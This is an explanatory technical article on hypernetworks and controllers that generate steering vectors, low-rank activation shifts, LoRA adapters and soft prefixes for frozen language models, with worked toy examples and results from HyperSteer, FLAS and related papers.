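# Hypernetworks That Steer Frozen Language Models

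## What it means to steer a model whose weights stay fixed

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output serves as part of another neural network. In one line of research, the hypernetwork takes in text, such as a task description, and outputs a small modification that changes how a language model behaves. The language model's own weights, the billions of numbers set during its training, don't change.

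A *frozen* language model is one whose weights stay fixed. A hypernetwork is one kind of *controller*, a trained network that produces or adjusts modifications to the frozen model, called *interventions*. The controller works from an *instruction*, a text that describes the wanted behaviour and is separate from the user's prompt to the frozen model. In an example from *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is a question about how to sort lists of numbers, and the instruction is to use C or C++ syntax in the output.

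### The forward pass and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A forward pass is the computation that turns the tokens so far into a prediction of the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a way that suits steering. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Each vector then goes through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Each layer computes a result from the current vector and adds it to that vector. At the end, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function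 turns the scores into probabilities.

Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Qwen3-8B, the open model that Li and Chen (2026) steer in *SKILL2STEER*, has 36 blocks, and each of its residual-stream activations contains 4,096 numbers.

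A vector added from outside enters the sum the same way a layer's output does. It stays there for every later layer to compute with unless one of them cancels it.

### Adding a vector, adding an adapter

A *steering vector* is a vector Δ that changes a model's behaviour when added to an activation *h*. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and a model writing a restaurant review had to choose between "terrible" and "excellent" as its next word. The first number is the score for "terrible" and the second is the score for "excellent". If a prompt produces *h* = (1.0, 0.5), softmax gives "terrible" a probability of 62% and "excellent" 38%. Adding Δ = (−0.5, 1.0) makes the activation (0.5, 1.5), and "excellent" rises to 73%. Adding 2Δ instead makes it (0, 2.5), and "excellent" rises to 92%. The multiplier on Δ is the *strength* of the intervention.

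The example puts the addition at the last step, where anyone can work out the effect by hand. Real steering vectors are usually added at a middle layer. The remaining layers then process the edited activation nonlinearly, so nobody can tell the outcome by looking at the vector alone.

Vectors at middle layers can have a very large effect. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and used gradient descent to find, for each target sentence, a vector that would make the model output it. With the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The same procedure scored 34 at the embedding and 7 just before the unembedding.

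Later work mostly targets behaviours rather than single sentences. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two opposing prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged such differences over many examples to get a more stable direction.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that developers attach to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced. Much of a transformer's computation is multiplying a vector *x* by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds a second term, so the output becomes W₀*x* + BA*x*. A has *r* rows and B has *r* columns, where *r*, the rank, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. B starts at zero,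 so an untrained adapter has no effect.

The change an adapter makes depends on the activation it receives. In the toy example, let W₀ be the identity matrix, which returns its input, and let A be the row (1, 0) and B the column (−0.5, 1.0). For the input (1.0, 0.5), A*x* equals 1 and the adapter adds (−0.5, 1.0), the same as the steering vector did. For the input (0, 0.5), A*x* equals 0 and the adapter adds nothing, whereas the steering vector would still add (−0.5, 1.0).

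### What "without changing the weights" means

Steering a model whose weights stay fixed means that the file of stored weights is the same before, during and after steering, and that anyone can remove the intervention to get the original model back. Text the model has already written still stays in the conversation. In work on frozen models, the weights also stay fixed while the controller is trained. Training passes the error backwards through the frozen model but updates only the controller's parameters.

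Steering does change the function that the model computes. While the intervention is active, the same prompt leads to different probabilities, as with the two words above. In that sense, a steered model is a different model with the same stored weights as the original. Results from testing the original's accuracy or refusals therefore can't be assumed to hold for the steered version unless the tests are rerun.

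Developers can also merge a LoRA adapter into the model by computing W = W₀ + BA once and storing W in place of W₀, removing the separate adapter path. In the toy example, the stored matrix changes from the identity to one with rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). The merged model gives the same outputs as the model with a separate adapter, but its weights have changed, so it can no longer be called frozen. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W₀, which works, apart from rounding error, for someone who has kept B and A.

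Merging is common because a merged LoRA adds no delay. Hu and colleagues found that older adapter designs, which insert extra layers into the model, slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% to 30% on single short requests. However, each merged model provides only one behaviour, so requests that need different adapters are harder to batch together.

Other interventions differ in how easily they merge into the model's weights. A constant vector added to every token's activation at some layer is a bias term, and an engineer could store it as one. SKILL2STEER multiplies the activation by a thin matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and then multiplies by a second thin matrix. No single weight matrix can absorb these steps, so the intervention has to remain a separate part.

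### The alternatives and their costs

The obvious alternative is prompting, which means specifying the wanted behaviour in the model's input text. It needs no training and works on models whose internals are not public. It also helps a good deal. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey et al., 2025) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct averages 55.8% on ten benchmarks, and 60.6% when a description of the task precedes each question.

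When a model is steered by a prompt, it has to process the extra text on every query and keep intermediate results for it in memory. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) measured more than 12 GB of additional memory when a 2-billion-parameter model answered a question about a text of 128,000 tokens, against less than 50 MB when a generated adapter carried the information. That text is an extreme case, far longer than the 8,000 tokens the model can handle properly. A one-sentence instruction takes almost no extra memory, so the saving matters mainly for long documents. Sun and colleagues also worry that users can talk a model out of following its prompt and that models lose track of instructions, which are problems for short instructions too.

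Fine-tuning, the other alternative, continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. It can work much better than a prompt. Abdalla and colleagues trained a LoRA on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and it scored 87.9%, compared with 58.9% for the task description alone. But on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, the trained adapter scored 57.0%, slightly below the description's 59.0%.

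Full fine-tuning of the largest models takes a lot of memory and storage. Hu and colleagues report that for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it uses 1.2 TB of GPU memory and produces a 350 GB file for every task. LoRA cut the memory to 350 GB and the file to 35 MB. Storing a hundred customised models then takes about 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

### Why generate the intervention

LoRA reduced the storage that adapters need, and according to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had already created hundreds of thousands of them. But each adapter still needed its own dataset and training job. Charakorn and colleagues note that the job has to be rerun whenever the underlying information changes, such as a user's preferences. Steering vectors have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the usual method, as described in *VISTA* (2026), someone has to choose a concept in advance and build a set of contrasting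 examples for it.

A hypernetwork replaces separate training for each task with a single training run on many tasks. Sun and colleagues write it as a function H: T → Θ, which maps a task *t* to parameters θ = H(*t*). The task can be a written instruction, and the parameters can be a steering vector or the matrices A and B of an adapter. For a new instruction, developers run one forward pass of H and attach the result to the frozen model, without a new dataset or gradient descent.

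Let *c* be the resources needed for data and training for one separate intervention, C the resources needed to train the hypernetwork, and *g* the resources needed for one forward pass through it. For N behaviours, training separate interventions takes N*c* and using a hypernetwork takes C + N*g*, so the hypernetwork takes fewer resources once N exceeds C/(*c* − *g*).

C can be large. The generator in SKILL2STEER has 537 million parameters and produces interventions of 2.36 million parameters each. Li and Chen trained it on roughly 170,000 documents and then on about 8,500 examples of an agent at work. Sun and colleagues list the compute needed for training as a limitation of their method. The hypernetwork in *VISTA*, which turns an estimate of a user's values into one steering vector for Llama-3-8B, is much smaller, with 2.4 million parameters.

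The size of *c* matters as much. The case for generation is good against trained adapters but weaker against vectors from contrasting examples, which can take very little work to build. Subramani and colleagues shifted the sentiment of restaurant reviews with 100 labelled sentences of each kind. For someone who wants five behaviours, building five vectors is probably better. The hypernetwork is worth training for someone who wants thousands, or who cannot list them in advance.

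The calculation also assumes that the generated intervention is about as good as the separate one. A separately trained adapter has at least been trained on its target behaviour, but the hypernetwork has to generalise to a *held-out* instruction, one it never saw in training. N should therefore include only the instructions for which it does.

### From 2016 to the present generators

The word "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks* by Ha, Dai and Le (2016), who credit Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 "fast weights" scheme, in which one network produces weight changes for another. Their aim was to save parameters, not to steer a frozen model. The hypernetwork's input was a short learned vector representing a layer of the main network, rather than a task description, and they trained both networks together. In one image-recognition experiment, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters expanded a vector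 of four numbers into 12,544 weights. The resulting network classified 99.24% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.28% for a conventional one.

Hypernetworks began taking text as input a few years later. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) presented a hypernetwork that generates adapters for a task from its description, but the procedure began by fine-tuning the language model itself. *HyperTuning* (Phang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) combined text input with a model that stayed frozen throughout. Its hypernetwork took up to 16 solved examples of a task and output either a LoRA or a prefix (extra vectors that the attention layers process as if they belonged to the prompt) for a frozen T5, an earlier language model from Google.

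The hypernetwork was trained in two stages. The first stage split 512-token passages into four consecutive segments. The frozen model received only the second segment, which was 32 tokens long, and had to predict the third. The hypernetwork received the first and fourth, and could lower the prediction error only by putting useful context into the parameters it generated. The second stage used a large collection of language tasks.

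On eight held-out tasks, the version with generated prefixes averaged 54.6%, compared with 54.8% for a T5 fully fine-tuned on the same training collection and 49.7% for a single learned prefix shared by all tasks. Phang and colleagues noted that a hypernetwork given a handful of examples could not match fine-tuning on a task's full data. It also generally did worse than a T5 trained to use the examples directly in its prompt, though that approach requires more computation per query.

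The generators of 2025 and 2026 apply the same scheme to newer models. Text-to-LoRA (2025) produces an adapter from a task description, Doc-to-LoRA produces one from a whole document, and HyperSteer produces a steering vector from an instruction. There is now enough of this work that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, treats hypernetwork-based steering as a separate class. *vSFT* (2026) points out that it is convenient to store and edit an adapter as ordinary text and turn it into parameters only when needed, which HyperTuning had only hinted at.

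Nearly all of these results come from open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, such as Gemma-2, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. An intervention requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the largest commercial models do not give to outsiders. The output of hypernetworks has also changed since 2016. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) observes that early hypernetworks mostly generated complete weight tensors for compact networks. Doing this is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so a controller's designers have to pick something much smaller for it to generate.

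## Choosing what the controller should generate

Designers mostly choose among four kinds of output. The smallest is a single steering vector for one layer. The second is a low-rank activation shift, a pair of thin matrices that use the current activation to compute the vector to add. Designers often place one at every layer. The third is a LoRA adapter, which attaches the same kind of pair to a weight matrix inside a layer. The fourth is a soft prefix, a set of learned vectors placed before the prompt, as in HyperTuning.

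The choice of what to generate limits what the controller can do, because training can only find edits of the chosen form. It also determines how many numbers the controller must produce for each instruction.

### An adapter is a shift that depends on the input

Multiplying out the LoRA formula shows how adapters relate to activation edits:

(W₀ + BA)*x* = W₀*x* + B(A*x*)

The second term is an activation edit computed from *x*. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write adapters and steering vectors in one formula, (W₀ + *m*₁ΔW)*h* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*), where *b* is a constant that the layer adds for every input, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ scale the changes ΔW and Δ*b*. A steering vector changes only *b*, and LoRA changes only the matrix W₀.

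Suppose A is the row (1, 0) and B is the column (0, 3). For *x* = (1, 2), A*x* is 1 and the adapter adds (0, 3). For *x* = (2, 2), A*x* is 2 and the adapter adds (0, 6). A fixed vector cannot do this, because it would have to equal both (0, 3) and (0, 6).

This adapter has rank 1, so its shift always lies along the same line and only the length and sign can vary. A rank-8 adapter can mix eight directions in proportions that depend on *x*.

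A trained adapter can add vectors in different directions at different tokens, but it doesn't always do so. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as always picking the risky option. It then compared the vectors an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along almost the same line. Fixed vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on every test except one about hidden triggers, where both failed.

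Surprisingly, a constant edit can produce conditional behaviour. In the trigger task, adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt made the model choose riskily when the prompt contained a trigger and safely when it didn't, at least on prompts like those in training. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes what later attention layers attend to in the prompt.

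Vectors trail weight training by more in mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.1% to 70.4% with vectors, 74.2% with a rank-4 LoRA and 76.5% with all weights trained. LoRA closed about two thirds of the gap between vectors and full training, although the researchers write that it always closes the gap. Most of the gain came from the vectors, and letting the shift depend on the input, as LoRA does, added about four points.

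### When an activation edit can replace fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out when an activation edit can do the same job as a change to the weights. They start with the MLP layer of models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which computes

D(φ(G*h*) ⊙ U*h*)

Here *h* is the activation entering the layer, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices G and U expand *h* into longer vectors, and D maps their product, *m*, back to the model's width.

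A small edit Δ*h* before the layer changes the two expanded vectors by GΔ*h* and UΔ*h*. Fine-tuning G and U changes them by (ΔG)*h* and (ΔU)*h*, and the rest of the layer processes both kinds of change the same way. Fine-tuning D also produces a term (ΔD)*m*. An edit before the layer produces no corresponding term, but an edit after the layer can add (ΔD)*m* directly.

The equivalence is first-order. It ignores terms that grow with the square of the change, so it gives little guidance about strong interventions.

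An edit can also be computed from the block's output, which is the sum of the block's input, the attention output and the MLP output. An edit computed from the MLP output alone has no access to the other two. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP output had only 40% to 70% of the block output's magnitude, depending on the layer. They also prove that a linear edit computed from the block output can imitate one computed from the MLP output with a relative squared error of Σ*w*ᵢ sin²θᵢ. Each *w*ᵢ is the share of the target edit's squared size along one of its main directions, and the angles θᵢ measure how differently the two outputs vary across a set of samples. The error is small if samples with similar MLP outputs also have similar block outputs.

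This argument matters only for edits computed from an activation. Adding a constant vector to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the block output, provided the model doesn't rescale the MLP output in between. The choice between these two sites therefore makes no difference for a controller that generates constant vectors.

Adila and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning and steering can do different things. Suppose a block computes *x* + F(*x*), where F turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, and the wanted output is 2*x* + F(*x*), which is −2 for *x* = −1 and 3 for *x* = 1. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight gives *x* + *a*F(*x*), which is −1 for *x* = −1 whatever *a* is. Steering by scaling the block's output gives *b*(*x* + F(*x*)), which needs *b* = 2 to be right for *x* = −1 but then gives 4 for *x* = 1. Using both, with *a* = ½ and *b* = 2, gives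 2(*x* + ½F(*x*)), which equals the wanted output.

The main experiment compared rank-8 linear shifts, trained at every block output, with a rank-8 LoRA, one trained vector per layer, and ReFT, an earlier method that makes low-rank edits to activations. The six benchmarks tested common-sense, mathematical and long-input reasoning. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points.

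| Model | Shift at every block | LoRA | ReFT | One vector per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

The shifts used about a tenth as many parameters as LoRA. The paper's abstract describes them as consistently better than LoRA, but the Qwen3-4B result contradicts this. Replacing the matrices with constant vectors lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.0 points. On Qwen3-4B, most of the vectors' shortfall came from ListOps, a test of long nested calculations, where they scored 65.3%, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning.

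These results are weaker evidence about where to intervene. ReFT also edits the residual stream, and Adila and colleagues applied it at every layer, so location can't explain why ReFT did so much worse. The main remaining difference is how the two methods parameterise their matrices. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of where to intervene from the effect of how to intervene.

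### Which layer to edit

If a controller outputs a single vector, someone has to choose which layer to put it in, a choice that editing every layer avoids. The best layer depends on the task. Wang and colleagues got their best results at layer 22 for risky and safe choices, layer 15 for identifying Tokyo from its distances to other cities, and layer 2 for recognising the function 3*x* + 2.

An edit at a very late layer can affect only the little computation that remains. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a vector trained at the last layer mostly changed the first generated word, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. A vector trained one layer earlier worked through the MLP and the unembedding and left attention patterns mostly unchanged. A controller for varied instructions therefore needs either to edit several layers or to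 choose the layer for each instruction.

### Converting an adapter into steering vectors

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive steering vectors from trained adapters. They multiply an adapter by a strength *s* and, for each of many prompts, compute the derivative of a layer's activation with respect to *s* at *s* = 0. This derivative is the direction in which the activation starts to move as the adapter is switched on. Averaging it over the prompts gives a constant vector. Adding the vectors from several adapters combines their behaviours.

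In the example with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 3), the derivative is (0, 3) for one input and (0, 6) for the other. Their average, (0, 4.5), overshoots the first by 1.5 and undershoots the second by 1.5, so the mean squared error is 2.25.

Kunda and colleagues prove that this averaging error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q bounds how fast the derivative changes with the input. The example has L = 1 and Q = 3, so the bound is 4.5. A separate error arises because an activation may follow a curve as *s* grows, while a steering vector moves it in a straight line. The bound on this error grows with *s*² and with the size of the second derivatives. Kunda and colleagues' method for combining adapters, HeRD-Merging, adds small correction matrices and adjusts their weights to keep both errors low.

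The experiments covered three behaviours: explaining through elaborate analogies, answering in bullet points and using archaic language. Each adapter was trained on about 10,000 examples written by GPT-5.5. Classifiers then checked whether the responses had the requested features, alone and in combination. With vectors at a single layer, average adherence over three models was 46.4%, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Most of the difference came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the scores were 64.7% and 25.4%. The lead on Gemma-4-E2B was only 0.7 points.

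Comparing the vectors with the adapters they came from, using both at every layer, is more informative. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the vectors reached 81.2% and the merged adapters 92.4%. The figures were 35.4% and 78.9% on Mistral-7B, and 34.3% and 68.5% on Gemma-4-E2B. Mistral-7B produced the requested analogies 0.3% of the time with vectors and 76.0% with adapters.

This is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant adapters that Wang and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. A preference for risk is a single tendency, whereas building an analogy requires different words at each step of an answer.

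### Soft prefixes

A soft prefix works through attention. For each token, an attention layer compares a query vector with the key vectors of all tokens so far, and uses the results to weight an average of their value vectors. A prefix adds extra keys and values. If a single prefix position has value *v* and receives weight α, the attention output changes from *o* to (1 − α)*o* + α*v*. This is a shift of α(*v* − *o*), so a prefix also edits activations in a way that depends on the input.

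Long inputs dilute a prefix's effect. If every position received equal attention, a single prefix position would get a tenth of the total with nine input tokens and a thousandth with 999. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes this trade-off between prefix and input. It also reports that prefixes can change attention patterns considerably, contrary to earlier claims that they can only add a bias to the attention output.

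Designers can put a prefix at the input alone, as made-up token embeddings, or at every layer. According to *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the every-layer version is more expressive than input embeddings, which are more expressive than any text prompt. Even a prefix at every layer has limits that weight changes can avoid. For example, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. No soft prefix can make this network an optimal predictor for a coin known to have one of two particular biases.

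Generating prefixes with a network is an old idea. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) recounts that training prefixes directly was unstable, so the inventors of prefix tuning had a small network generate them during training and then discarded the network. HyperLlama, the hypernetwork in *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024), generates prefixes for new tasks. However, further training that started from these prefixes did worse than ordinary prefix tuning with the small network.

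### Size and access

For a model with 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a rank-8 shift takes 65,536 numbers per layer. A prefix position needs a key and a value at every layer (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022), which takes 294,912 numbers across all layers, or fewer in models whose attention heads share keys and values.

| Output | Numbers | Size at 16 bits each | Access needed to apply it |
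| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vector at one layer | 4,096 | 8 KB | Add to one layer's activations |
| One vector per layer | 147,456 | 295 KB | Add to every layer's activations |
| Rank-8 shift at every layer | 2,359,296 | 4.7 MB | Read and edit every layer's activations |
| Rank-8 LoRA, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix per layer | 2,359,296 | 4.7 MB | Attach parameters to weight matrices |
| 10-position prefix, input only | 40,960 | 82 KB | Supply embeddings in place of tokens |
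| 10-position prefix at every layer | 2,949,120 | 5.9 MB | Write to the stored keys and values |

In the table, LoRA and the rank-8 shift take the same number of numbers only because LoRA is applied to just one square matrix per layer. MLP matrices are larger. If the MLP expands activations to 12,288 numbers, a rank-8 LoRA on its three matrices takes 14.2 million numbers over 36 layers, six times as many as the shift.

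An intervention of a few megabytes is rarely a problem to store, but generating it can require a large controller. Suppose the controller summarises an instruction in 1,024 numbers and a final matrix turns the summary into the intervention. That matrix has 4.2 million entries if the intervention is one steering vector, and 2.4 billion, as many as a small language model has parameters, if it is a rank-8 shift at every layer. Reusing one smaller matrix to generate each layer's shift in turn reduces this to 67 million.

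Applying an intervention takes less access than training its controller, which needs gradients through the frozen model for every kind of output.

### Matching the output to the task

A prompt is enough when the text is short and the model already follows it reliably, and it is the only option when the provider accepts only text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that no frozen transformer can produce every possible set of answers to certain questions through text prompts of manageable length. It also proves that prompts much shorter than a task rarely make a model succeed if it fails without them, and that much longer prompts tend to make the model give the same answer to all questions that share a length and last token. These theorems treat a task as a list of questions with arbitrary answers. A request for bullet points is far less demanding,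 so the limits matter more for teaching a model new material than for changing its style.

A single steering vector suits one tendency that the model already has, such as caution or a positive tone, especially when thousands of vectors need to be stored. It can also work alongside a prompt, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. It is a poor choice for requests with several parts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors in combinations of up to four and found that the text showed the wanted traits less well and became less coherent as more vectors were combined.

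Letting the strength vary from token to token improves on a constant vector with little extra computation. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes the strength from the activation itself, which makes the edit rank 1, like the small adapter above. The method outperformed existing steering methods but fell short of prompting on complicated instructions.

Those instructions are a reason to use a higher rank. If the designers can run extra code at every layer, low-rank shifts at the block outputs, which SKILL2STEER uses, give most of the benefit of fine-tuning and require few generated numbers. LoRA is the safer choice when the behaviours have to combine, or when engineers want to merge the result into the weights. The evidence for both comes from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with interventions trained separately for each task rather than generated. A soft prefix makes sense when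 inputs are short and the serving software accepts embeddings but not adapters. Its influence is likely to fade in long conversations unless the prefix is also long.

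## Generating activation edits from an instruction

HyperSteer generates the smallest kind of output, one steering vector for one layer. Its instructions are short descriptions such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". The controller has to turn that description into a vector that makes the frozen model refer to Java interfaces in its answer, whatever the user asked about.

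### From the instruction to the vector

The controller starts as a trimmed copy of the frozen model, so it can process English text before its own training begins. Sun and colleagues kept 22 of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and 34 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. Their best version works like this:

1. The frozen model processes the user's prompt, and the controller receives the resulting activations at layer 20, one per token.
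2. The controller processes the instruction. In each of its blocks, self-attention moves information between the instruction's tokens.
3. Each block also has a cross-attention layer. The queries come from the instruction's tokens, while the keys and values come from the frozen model's activations, so every instruction token gets a weighted average of information about the prompt.
4. After the last block, a small MLP converts the vector at the instruction's last token into the steering vector Δ.
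5. The frozen model adds Δ to its layer-20 activation at every token and writes its answer.

The controller takes both the instruction and the prompt as input, so Δ differs between prompts but stays the same within a single answer. The cross-attention layers add about as many parameters as the trimming removed, so the controller for Gemma-2-2B is as large as Gemma-2-2B itself.

### Training through the frozen model

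Sun and colleagues took about 16,000 instructions from AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods. Each instruction came with 72 prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers, which respond to the prompt and also follow the instruction. The loss is the cross-entropy of the target answer:

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, Δ)

Here *x* is the prompt, yᵢ is the *i*-th token of the target answer, and *p* is the probability the frozen model assigns to this token when Δ is applied. L is small when the steered model assigns the target answer a high probability.

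To reduce L, training has to establish how each of the controller's weights ψ affects it. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

dL/dψ = Σₜ (dL/dhₜ) · (dΔ/dψ)

The vector hₜ is the edited layer-20 activation at token *t*. The first factor measures how the loss responds to a small change in that activation. Computing it takes a backward pass from the output through every layer after layer 20. The second factor measures how Δ responds to a small change in the controller's weights, ψ. The optimiser uses the product to update ψ and leaves the language model's weights frozen.

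In the restaurant-review example from earlier, the activation (1.0, 0.5) gave "terrible" a probability of 62% and "excellent" 38%. Suppose the target word is "excellent". The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the two scores is (0.62, −0.62), which is each word's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct word. If training moves Δ from (0, 0) to (−0.62, 0.62), the probability of "excellent" rises to 68%. In Gemma, the backward pass also has to carry such a derivative through several layers to find the direction at layer 20 that makes the target word more likely.

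The target answers are fluent and on topic, so a vector that garbled the text would raise the loss, even though the loss has no separate term for fluency or relevance. The controller also learns an implicit model of how the frozen model responds to its vectors, while other methods predict that response explicitly.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version of the controller to reproduce vectors Δ* from ReFT-r1, a method that trains one vector per instruction. This version minimised 1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖², which needs no backward pass through the frozen model. In a small test on held-out instructions, it scored 0.375, compared with 0.340 for the same controller trained on cross-entropy. However, it requires first training a separate vector for each training instruction.

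### What access to the prompt adds

Sun and colleagues compared three variants. The first gives the controller only the instruction. The second appends the user's prompt to the instruction as text. The third is the cross-attention version above, with fewer layers so that all three have about the same number of parameters. In the table, "held-in" means that training included the instruction but not the test prompts. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine a judge model's ratings of whether the answer shows the wanted behaviour, responds to the prompt and reads fluently.

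| Method | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-out | 2B, held-in | 9B, held-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| Prompt added as text | 0.480 | 0.760 | 0.547 | 0.842 |
| Cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.934 | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | – | – | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting baseline | 0.762 | 1.091 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On held-in instructions (those in the training set) for the 2B model, the instruction-only variant scored about the same as ReFT-r1, so producing the vectors with a shared network did not noticeably lower the score. On held-out instructions, the variant's score fell by 0.139.

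Giving the controller access to the prompt more than made up for this loss. Adding the prompt as text raised the held-out score by 0.107, and cross-attention raised it by a further 0.128. Both variants receive the same prompt, but cross-attention supplies it as the frozen model's activations at the layer where the vector will go. The attention maps suggest that the controller uses this information coarsely, since nearly all instruction tokens attend to the same few prompt tokens.

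Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that HyperSteer performs on par with prompting. This holds for held-in instructions, but on held-out ones HyperSteer fell short of prompting by 0.154 on the 2B model and 0.157 on the 9B model, so a larger frozen model didn't narrow the gap. The held-out comparison matters more because held-out instructions are the main reason to train a generator.

HyperSteer compares more favourably with separately trained vectors. It scored 0.608 on held-out instructions, well above ReFT-r1's 0.509, even though ReFT-r1 had trained on each of its test instructions. The two scores come from different sets of 500 instructions, but prompting did about equally well on both, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

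### More instructions and smaller controllers

Held-out scores rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of training instructions, from 10 to 16,000. The cross-attention variant scored highest at every training-set size.

Training HyperSteer on more instructions also reduced the compute per instruction. Sun and colleagues measured how much compute it needed to reach ReFT-r1's loss on ten held-in instructions, and divided that by the number of training instructions, *n*. The results, in teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), fit the curve 87.7 + 1,521e^(−0.0034*n*). One ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 teraFLOPs, so on this curve HyperSteer uses less compute per instruction once it trains on more than about 280 instructions.

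At 16,000 instructions, the curve gives about 88 teraFLOPs per instruction, or 1.4 million teraFLOPs in total. The same compute would train about 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors, which is the break-even point described in the first section. Someone who needs fewer vectors uses less compute by training them one at a time, not counting the work of collecting data for each.

Sun and colleagues also varied the controller's design, in tests with ten instructions and one pass through the training data. Cutting the controller from 20 blocks to 2 lowered the held-in score only from 0.733 to 0.707, but lowered the held-out score from 0.623 to 0.549. Starting from random weights instead of a copy of Gemma had the opposite pattern, lowering the held-in score by 0.132 and the held-out score by 0.041. This is surprising, because knowledge of language should help most with unfamiliar instructions, but with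 ten test instructions the pattern may be due to chance.

### Replacing the vector with a velocity field

HyperSteer sets its steering vector before the frozen model generates any text. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) introduced FLAS, which computes a new edit at every token and builds it up in several small steps.

FLAS trains a velocity field *v*(*h*, *t*, *c*). Given an activation *h*, a time *t* and an instruction *c*, this function returns the direction and speed at which the activation should move. The activation follows the field from time 0 to time T, called the flow time. An exact solution would require integrating a differential equation, so FLAS approximates it with N steps of Euler's method:

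hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · *v*(hₖ, *k*T/N, *c*), for *k* = 0, …, N − 1

FLAS starts from h₀, the frozen model's activation at layer 20, and replaces it with h_N. By default, it uses three steps and a flow time of 2.

For example, suppose a field returns (−*b*, *a*) at the point (*a*, *b*), and start at (1, 0) with T = 2 and N = 2. The first velocity is (0, 1), so the activation moves to (1, 1). The velocity there is (−1, 1), so the activation ends at (0, 2). The path can bend because the velocity is recomputed at each step, whereas a single step of length 2 would have moved the activation in a straight line to (1, 2).

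An ordinary steering vector is the special case in which the field always returns the same vector δ. The activation then ends at *h* + Tδ regardless of the number of steps, and T is the steering strength.

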